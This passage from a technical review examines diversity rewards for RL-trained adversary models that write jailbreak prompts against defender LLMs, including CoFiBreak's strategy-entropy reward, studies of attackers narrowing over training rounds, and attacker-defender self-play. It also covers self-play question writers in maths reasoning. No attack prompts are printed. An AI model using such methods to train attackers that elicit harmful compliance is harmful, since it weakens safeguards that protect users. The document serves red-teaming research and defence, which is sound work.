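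Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, replaces the reward r(o) of outcome o with r(o)/p(o) and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. (If the divisor could vary, it would cancel the outcome's probability in the average and leave nothing to optimise.) The resulting updates follow the gradient of

Σ r(o) · log p(o)

which is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence in the direction that DMPO tries to approximate.

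Like the cross-entropy bonus, inverse scaling favours rare outcomes, but it gives a failed prompt no reward, however rare the prompt is. Rarity also has a much stronger effect under inverse scaling. For a prompt that the adversary writes once in a million attempts, the cross-entropy bonus would add 13.8γ to the reward, while inverse scaling would multiply the reward by a million.

If the divisor came from the previous round and stayed fixed, inverse scaling would fail just as the cross-entropy bonus does, because all the probability would go to the prompt with the largest r(x)/q_{t−1}(x). Updating the divisor frequently prevents this. Sinha and colleagues estimate it from each GRPO group as the share of answers that reach the same outcome, with a minimum value to limit extreme rewards. Suppose 12 answers in a group of 16 reach A, 4 reach B, and all have a reward of 1 before scaling. After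 scaling, the reward is 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B. The average is 2, so GRPO makes A less likely and B more likely.

In an experiment that closely resembles the problem of many wordings for one idea, a model moves through a grid to either of two equally rewarding endpoints, with 35 routes to the first and 7 to the second. An entropy bonus over whole routes would, at its optimum, favour the first endpoint five to one. GRPO with entropy regularisation sent almost every attempt to the first endpoint, while inverse scaling kept the two about equally common.

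The next table shows the share of acceptable answers that models found on three kinds of reasoning problem.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The estimate of the divisor is sensitive to group size. On causal graphs, with a minimum of 0.2, the share was 42.0% for groups of 8, 43.9% for 16, 25.6% for 32 and 42.2% for 64. The main result of 43.9% is the best of the 15 combinations tested, though the worst, at 17.6%, was still slightly above GRPO.

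Inverse scaling also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. The softmax depends instead on the size of the reward units, as the earlier example with four prompts shows.

| Change to the attack rewards | Proportional to reward (A, B, C, D) | Softmax with γ = 0.1 (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346, 0.308, 0.269, 0.077 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090, 0.0006 |
| Add 1 to each | 0.288, 0.273, 0.258, 0.182 | No change |
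| Multiply each by 10 | No change | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0, almost 0 |

Neither change affects the ranking of the prompts, and a classifier's scores have no natural scale. The final amount of variety therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

Another difficulty is that inverse scaling has no effect when all the prompts in a group are different. In a group of 16 different prompts, each one makes up 1/16 of the group, so the method multiplies every reward by 16, and GRPO's normalisation then removes this common factor. To be useful for an adversary, inverse scaling needs a way to detect when two different prompts express the same idea.

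### Rewarding strategies that are rare in the batch

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, use a fixed list of strategies for this purpose. Their adversary writes a group of conversations for each harmful request, and a judge model labels the strategies in every turn. Let p_i(k) be the share of conversation i's labels that belong to strategy k, and let p̄(k) be the average of these shares over the n conversations in the group. Conversation i earns

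−Σ p_i(k) · log p̄(k) − α · H(p_i)

With α = 0, only the first term remains. Its average over the group is

−(1/n) · Σ_i Σ_k p_i(k) · log p̄(k) = −Σ_k p̄(k) · log p̄(k) = H(p̄)

because averaging p_i(k) over the conversations gives p̄(k). So the average reward is the entropy of the strategies in the current batch, which estimates the entropy of the adversary's current distribution over strategies.

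For example, if six of eight conversations use only strategy 1 and two use only strategy 2, each of the six gets a bonus of 0.288 and each of the two gets 1.386. The average is 0.562, which is the entropy of a 75/25 split. The bonus must be computed separately for each conversation because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would cancel a bonus that was the same for the whole group.

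The formula is a cross-entropy, like the bonus in Zheng and colleagues' theory, but the reference distribution comes from the current batch instead of the previous round. A strategy therefore loses its advantage as soon as it becomes common. But the size of the group limits the estimate. With eight conversations that use one strategy each, the estimated entropy can't exceed ln 8, or about 2.08, and a strategy that wasn't sampled has no effect.

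With α = 1, the average reward is H(p̄) minus the average entropy within each conversation. This difference measures how much the conversations differ from one another, by De Paola and colleagues' formula. Song and colleagues use α = 0.3, and only sufficiently effective conversations can receive the reward.

They add a second reward for differences in content, because an adversary could use many strategies and still repeat the same template. Ordinary comparisons of meaning work badly here because they mostly reflect the request. With one embedding model, the average similarity between prompts for the same request was 0.72 when they used the same strategy and 0.65 when they used different ones. Prompts that used the same strategy for different requests had a similarity of only 0.35. The researchers therefore remove information about the request from the embeddings before comparing them.

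On two standard sets of harmful requests, the adversary had a diversity score of 0.363. A comparable adversary with the same attack reward but no diversity reward scored 0.174 and 0.197. Another method scored slightly higher on the second set, at 0.366. These scores use the same kind of embedding distance as the content reward, so some improvement is unsurprising.

A count of strategies is better evidence, because it uses a list of 397 strategies that was not used in training. For the same number of successful attacks, the adversary used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as the strongest comparison method.

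In a smaller test, removing either reward lowered the diversity score, from 0.259 for the full method to 0.235 without the strategy reward and 0.177 without the content reward. The embeddings in that test still contained information about the request, so it may understate the strategy reward's contribution.

The method can reward only the distinctions in its list. If the adversary discovers two new techniques and the judge gives both the same label, the strategy reward treats them as one. A list with overly fine distinctions would reward superficial changes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list can't incorporate new strategies during training. They suggest grouping prompts automatically as training proceeds, but warn that this might make training unstable.

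## Runs observed over many rounds: narrowing, cycling and recovery in co-trained generators

Testing for the predicted jumps between narrow sets of prompts requires measuring a generator's output round by round. A few studies have done this for text generators. None used the cross-entropy bonus, but they offer evidence on when generators narrow and whether they return to earlier output.

### Three adversaries that narrowed as they improved

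Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the loss of variety reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Both papers come from Microsoft. In three runs, a 14-billion-parameter adversary trained with GRPO against a smaller defender. Each of the 12 rounds updated the adversary twice and the defender once. The adversary received a reward of 1 for a successful prompt and 0 for a failure. Its objective also included a small KL penalty towards the starting model (weight 0.005), but no reward for variety.

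After each of its 24 updates, the adversary wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests that were not in its training data. Tava calculated spread as the average distance in meaning between prompts for the same request, divided by the untrained adversary's average. A spread of 1 means no change, and an adversary that wrote a single prompt for each request would have a spread of 0. The table shows attack success against the original, untrained defender, so the results don't depend on how much the defender learned.

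| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread after the first or second update | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| Spread after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Spread after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Spread after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three adversaries ended with a little over 60% of their original spread, but the declines weren't steady. Run 1 fell to 0.66 at update 16, recovered to 0.83 two updates later and then fell again.

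Attack reward alone can produce an early rise like those in two of the runs. Suppose an adversary writes a useless prompt 95% of the time and an unrelated, effective one 5% of the time. Two prompts drawn at random then differ 9.5% of the time. As training makes the effective prompt more common, this figure rises to 50% when the two are equally common, then falls back to 9.5% when the effective prompt reaches 95%. Tava's untrained adversaries nearly always failed, so their first successes were rare too, and training that made them more common could have increased the spread before reducing it.

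### How narrow the adversaries became

None of the adversaries came close to collapsing to a single prompt. Near-duplicates, which Tava defines as prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from between 0% and 4.5% before training to between 13% and 21% at the last update. Most prompts for a request were still distinct by this measure, although some may have been paraphrases of the same idea.

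Part of the measured decline comes from longer prompts. Even before training, long prompts for the same request had more similar embeddings than short ones, and by the end of training the average prompt was between 1.16 and 2.07 times its original length. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the final spread was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. This comparison was not in the original plan, and it can't fully correct for length because its group of longest prompts has no upper limit on length.

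The spread also indicates little about which strategies an adversary uses. Tava sorted successful training prompts into seven broad strategies with an automated classifier. Across the three runs, one strategy grew from 14% of successes in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. At the last update it accounted for 79% of successes in run 1 and 32% in run 3, although the two runs had almost the same spread (0.64 and 0.62). The measures can differ because the spread compares prompts for a single request, while the strategy shares combine all requests. An adversary could use different strategies for different requests and still repeat itself on each one.

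Some of the narrowing may reflect the loss of prompts that never worked. Tava's defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so each prompt either succeeds or fails against a given defender. In theory, the KL penalty would then leave all successful prompts in the proportions they had under the starting model. If those prompts were less varied than the starting model's output as a whole, the spread would fall even at the exact optimum. Comparing the final prompts with the untrained adversaries' successful prompts would test this, but the untrained adversaries had only 20 successes across the three runs.

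Spread and attack success moved in opposite directions, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. But spread was just as strongly correlated with the number of updates, so these figures can't show that success caused the narrowing. Tava also stopped after seeing clear declines at update 22, which makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat optimistic.

### Question writers that return to old questions

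Research on mathematical reasoning has looked more directly at whether a generator goes back to what it wrote before. In a self-play method called R-Zero, one copy of a language model writes questions and another learns to solve them, and the two take turns training. The solver answers each question several times. If s is the share of its answers that agree with the most common one, the question writer earns

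min(s, 1 − s)

which is highest when s is one half. The aim is to produce questions that are difficult but not impossible.

R-Zero also penalises repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by shared wording, and each question loses reward in proportion to its group's share of the batch. If group k has share c_k, the average penalty is proportional to Σ c_k², the sum that Yun and colleagues subtract from 1 in their categorical distance. The penalty therefore encourages variety within the current batch but does not depend on earlier rounds, so a type of question that disappeared in round 2 can return in round 4 with no extra penalty.

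Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds and decide whether it was essentially a duplicate. Under R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training. Questions within the same round also became more alike, even though the repetition penalty was falling.

Li, He and colleagues describe this as cycling. It resembles the alternation predicted under a cross-entropy bonus, but R-Zero's penalty only lets the question writer return to older questions, without rewarding it for leaving its latest ones.

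However, the duplicate rate can't show that the generator cycles. The next table shows three generators that each write one type of question per round.

| Types written in rounds 1 to 5 | Repeats the previous round | Repeats any earlier round |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | Always | Always |
| A, B, A, B, A | Never | From round 3 |
| A, B, C, D, E | Never | Never |

From round 3 onwards, both generators have a duplicate rate of 100%, although the first has settled and the second is cycling. Telling them apart requires comparing each round separately with each earlier one, and Li, He and colleagues don't report those comparisons.

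The rate would also tend to rise for a generator that never changed, because a growing pool of earlier questions is more likely to contain a close match. Its absolute level is probably too high as well, because the judge was instructed to count questions as duplicates if they used the same mathematical technique, and to favour that verdict when in doubt.

### Adding a memory of earlier rounds

The comparison with the paper's own method, also called R-Diverse, is more informative because that method's pool of earlier questions also grows. The method's duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53%. R-Diverse stores questions that pass a difficulty filter and applies two penalties to each new question, one for its similarity to the closest stored question and one for its average similarity to all of them. The first penalty avoids the weakness that Zhao and colleagues found in averages, since one close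 match is enough to trigger it.

To recognise reworded problems, R-Diverse uses another model to translate each question into a short program with generic variable names, then compares embeddings of the programs. The duplicate test uses these embeddings to find the nearest earlier questions, so it isn't fully independent of the reward.

Li, He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for five rounds and averaged the solver's scores on seven mathematics tests. With R-Zero, the average rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in round 3, then fell to 42.9% in round 5. With R-Diverse, it kept rising and reached 52.6%. Removing the two memory penalties lowered that figure to 49.9%, and removing the program-based comparison lowered it to 50.5%. These tests measured the solver's accuracy, so they don't show how much each part contributed to the variety of the questions.

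*OCNR* (2026) likewise attributes the decline to question writers that drift towards a narrow set of familiar problems. It trains a detector on the problems used in earlier rounds and penalises new ones that the detector classifies as already seen. The detector works on the solver's internal representations, so it can treat two differently worded problems as the same if the solver represents them similarly.

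*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) tracks topics instead of individual questions. It divides an existing collection of mathematics problems into 128 clusters and assigns each new question to the nearest one. The untrained model's questions covered 89 clusters. After training with R-Zero, they covered 65, and one cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average. Questions from Mishra's method, Prism, covered 107 clusters.

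Prism multiplies a question's difficulty reward by

1 + 5 · exp(−n_k / n̄)

where n_k is the number of earlier questions in cluster k and n̄ is the average over all clusters. A question from an unused cluster can earn up to six times as much as an equally difficult one from a heavily used cluster. Questions that are too easy or too hard earn nothing, however rare their topic.

The counts carry over between rounds and shrink by 1% after every batch. Mishra trains the question writer for only four rounds of six batches each, so the first batch still has about 79% of its original weight at the end. The bonus is therefore close to a bonus based on the mixture of all past rounds. In the earlier four-prompt example, that kind of bonus prevented the adversary from alternating between A and B.

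Prism makes a second change that could also explain the wider coverage. At the start of each round, it replaces the question writer with a copy of the latest solver, which removes tendencies the old writer had acquired. Mishra tested the two changes separately but measured only their effect on accuracy, on one test of 500 problems. The coverage reward alone raised accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, or about four problems. The replacement alone lowered it by 0.48 points, and the two together raised it by 1.42. Prism's coverage figures also use the same clusters as its reward, so the gain might be smaller if the topics were divided differently.

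### Better comparisons without a memory

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found less reason to think a memory is essential. They sampled 200 of R-Zero's training questions from each round and had a language model group them by underlying task. The five largest groups grew from 17% of the questions in round 1 to 69% in round 5.

R-Zero's own grouping missed much of this repetition because it compares wording. In a sample from round 5, it split the largest type of question into 22 groups. Suppose such a type made up 44% of a batch and the 22 groups were equally large. With a penalty weight of 1, each question of that type would lose 0.02 in reward, compared with 0.44 if R-Zero had put them all in one group.

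Their alternative, R-Quest, compares each question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch. The question gets no difficulty reward if a model judges any of the eight to be the same type. When a share p of the batch is of one type, a question of that type passes with a probability of about (1 − p)^8, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. A question type therefore becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common, as it would under an entropy bonus on question types.

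With this method, the five largest groups made up only 24% of the questions in round 5, although R-Quest has no memory of earlier rounds. This suggests that some of the benefit credited to memory may come from better comparisons between questions. The paper measures repetition only within rounds, so R-Quest may still return to old question types in later rounds.

Li, Huang and colleagues also re-ran the older methods. The table shows the highest average score each method reached on seven mathematics tests during five rounds, again with a 4-billion-parameter model.

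| Method | What it compares a new question with | Memory of earlier rounds | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | The wording of questions in the same batch | No | 49.10% |
| *OCNR* | Problems used in earlier training | Yes | 49.57% |
| R-Diverse | Solution programs from the same batch and earlier rounds | Yes | 49.82% |
| R-Quest | The tasks in eight questions from the same batch | No | 51.64% |

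R-Diverse leads R-Zero by only 0.7 points here, compared with 3.5 in its own paper. The smaller figure may be too low, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, but the difference is a reason for caution about the original gain.

### Declines that repetition doesn't explain

Falling accuracy is an unreliable sign of repetition, because R-Zero's questions also became worse. Li, Huang and colleagues report that the share of valid questions (clear, complete and free of contradictions) fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. The reward may encourage invalid questions, since a question that makes no sense can divide the solver's answers as evenly as a difficult one. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with moderate agreement, lowered the valid share in round 5 further, to about 28%.

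R-Quest trains the solver to reject invalid questions and penalises the writer when most of the solver's attempts reject a question. In ten-round runs without this feedback, accuracy collapsed towards the end. Without the novelty check, accuracy declined more gently and stayed above that of the untrained model. Validity therefore seems to have mattered more than variety in preventing the late decline.

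More variety didn't always help either. Raising the number of comparisons from eight to 16 reduced the share of the five largest groups in round 4 from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the solver did worse. The authors suggest that the stricter check also rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which were useful for training.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about self-play in general. A strict filter on the training data prevented collapse under every reward tested, and no reward prevented it without the filter. The paper judges collapse by the stability of training and performance, so the result doesn't show that a filter preserves variety. The result may still matter for adversaries, which can collect classifier mistakes much as R-Zero's writer collected invalid questions.

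### Whether a learning defender keeps the adversary varied

The prompts from Tava's adversaries became less varied even though the defender kept learning. Liu and colleagues found that variety increased under what seem to be similar conditions. They compared a model trained to play both roles with one trained only as the adversary, against a fixed defender. Neither adversary earned a reward for diversity. Over eight runs, prompts became more varied in self-play and less varied against the fixed defender. By the end, the self-play prompts scored 21.8% higher on an embedding-based measure of variety.

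Tava measured variety among several prompts for the same request, whereas Liu and colleagues measured it across training batches, in which the adversary rewrites many different starting prompts. A learning defender could therefore lead an adversary to keep using its varied inputs while the adversary's attempts on each input become more alike.

The adversary facing a fixed defender did seem to ignore whether its starting prompt was harmful. Half of the starting prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and the adversary earned a small reward for keeping each one in its original category. By the end of training it did this only about half the time, as would happen if it made every prompt harmful or every prompt harmless. In theory, an adversary facing a fixed defender will use whichever category works better. If the defender is also learning, both categories can be worth using, as in the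 earlier game with a harmful request and its harmless look-alike.

In a third set of runs, training the defender alongside the adversary wasn't enough on its own to keep the prompts varied. In most of the self-play runs, the model wrote out reasoning, hidden from the other role, before each prompt or answer. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, self-play produced less varied prompts than any other setup, including the adversary trained against a fixed defender. Adding the hidden reasoning raised the diversity score by 45.3%, about twice the gain from replacing the fixed defender with self-play.

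Without hidden reasoning, the defender also complied with only 47% of test prompts that were harmless but designed to look harmful, compared with 92% for self-play with hidden reasoning. The adversary wins when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, so it may have been able to keep winning with just one type of these prompts, which would leave it little incentive to vary them.

In self-play, the same model attacks and defends, so training it to defend also changes the parameters it uses to attack. The extra variety compared with training against a fixed defender could therefore come from sharing a model instead of from facing a defender that learns. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with separate models, a learning defender alone increased variety on only two of three datasets.

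*TriPlay-RL* doesn't show whether training the defender keeps attacks varied, because its penalty for attacks that resemble past successes could account for any variety that survives. The reward for new attacks that Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI use in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-Generated Rewards and Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning* would create the same problem. To isolate the defender's effect, researchers would have to compare a learning defender with a frozen one under the same diversity reward.

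### Finding the cause of narrowing

Tava's runs have the opposite limitation. They have no diversity reward that could hide the adversary's natural tendency, but they also have no comparison group. The narrowing could come from the attack reward, GRPO's updates to the adversary, changes in the defender, or a combination. Tava lists two missing comparisons, a run with a frozen defender and a run without the added stabilising techniques, and notes that testing whether narrowing can be prevented would require runs with a remedy.

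Tava's adversaries first fell below 75% of their original spread at updates 12, 10 and 11, and run 1's spread stayed above its starting value for the first eight updates. If researchers had added a cross-entropy or entropy bonus to run 1 and stopped at update 8, they could easily have credited the bonus with variety that the adversary showed without one.
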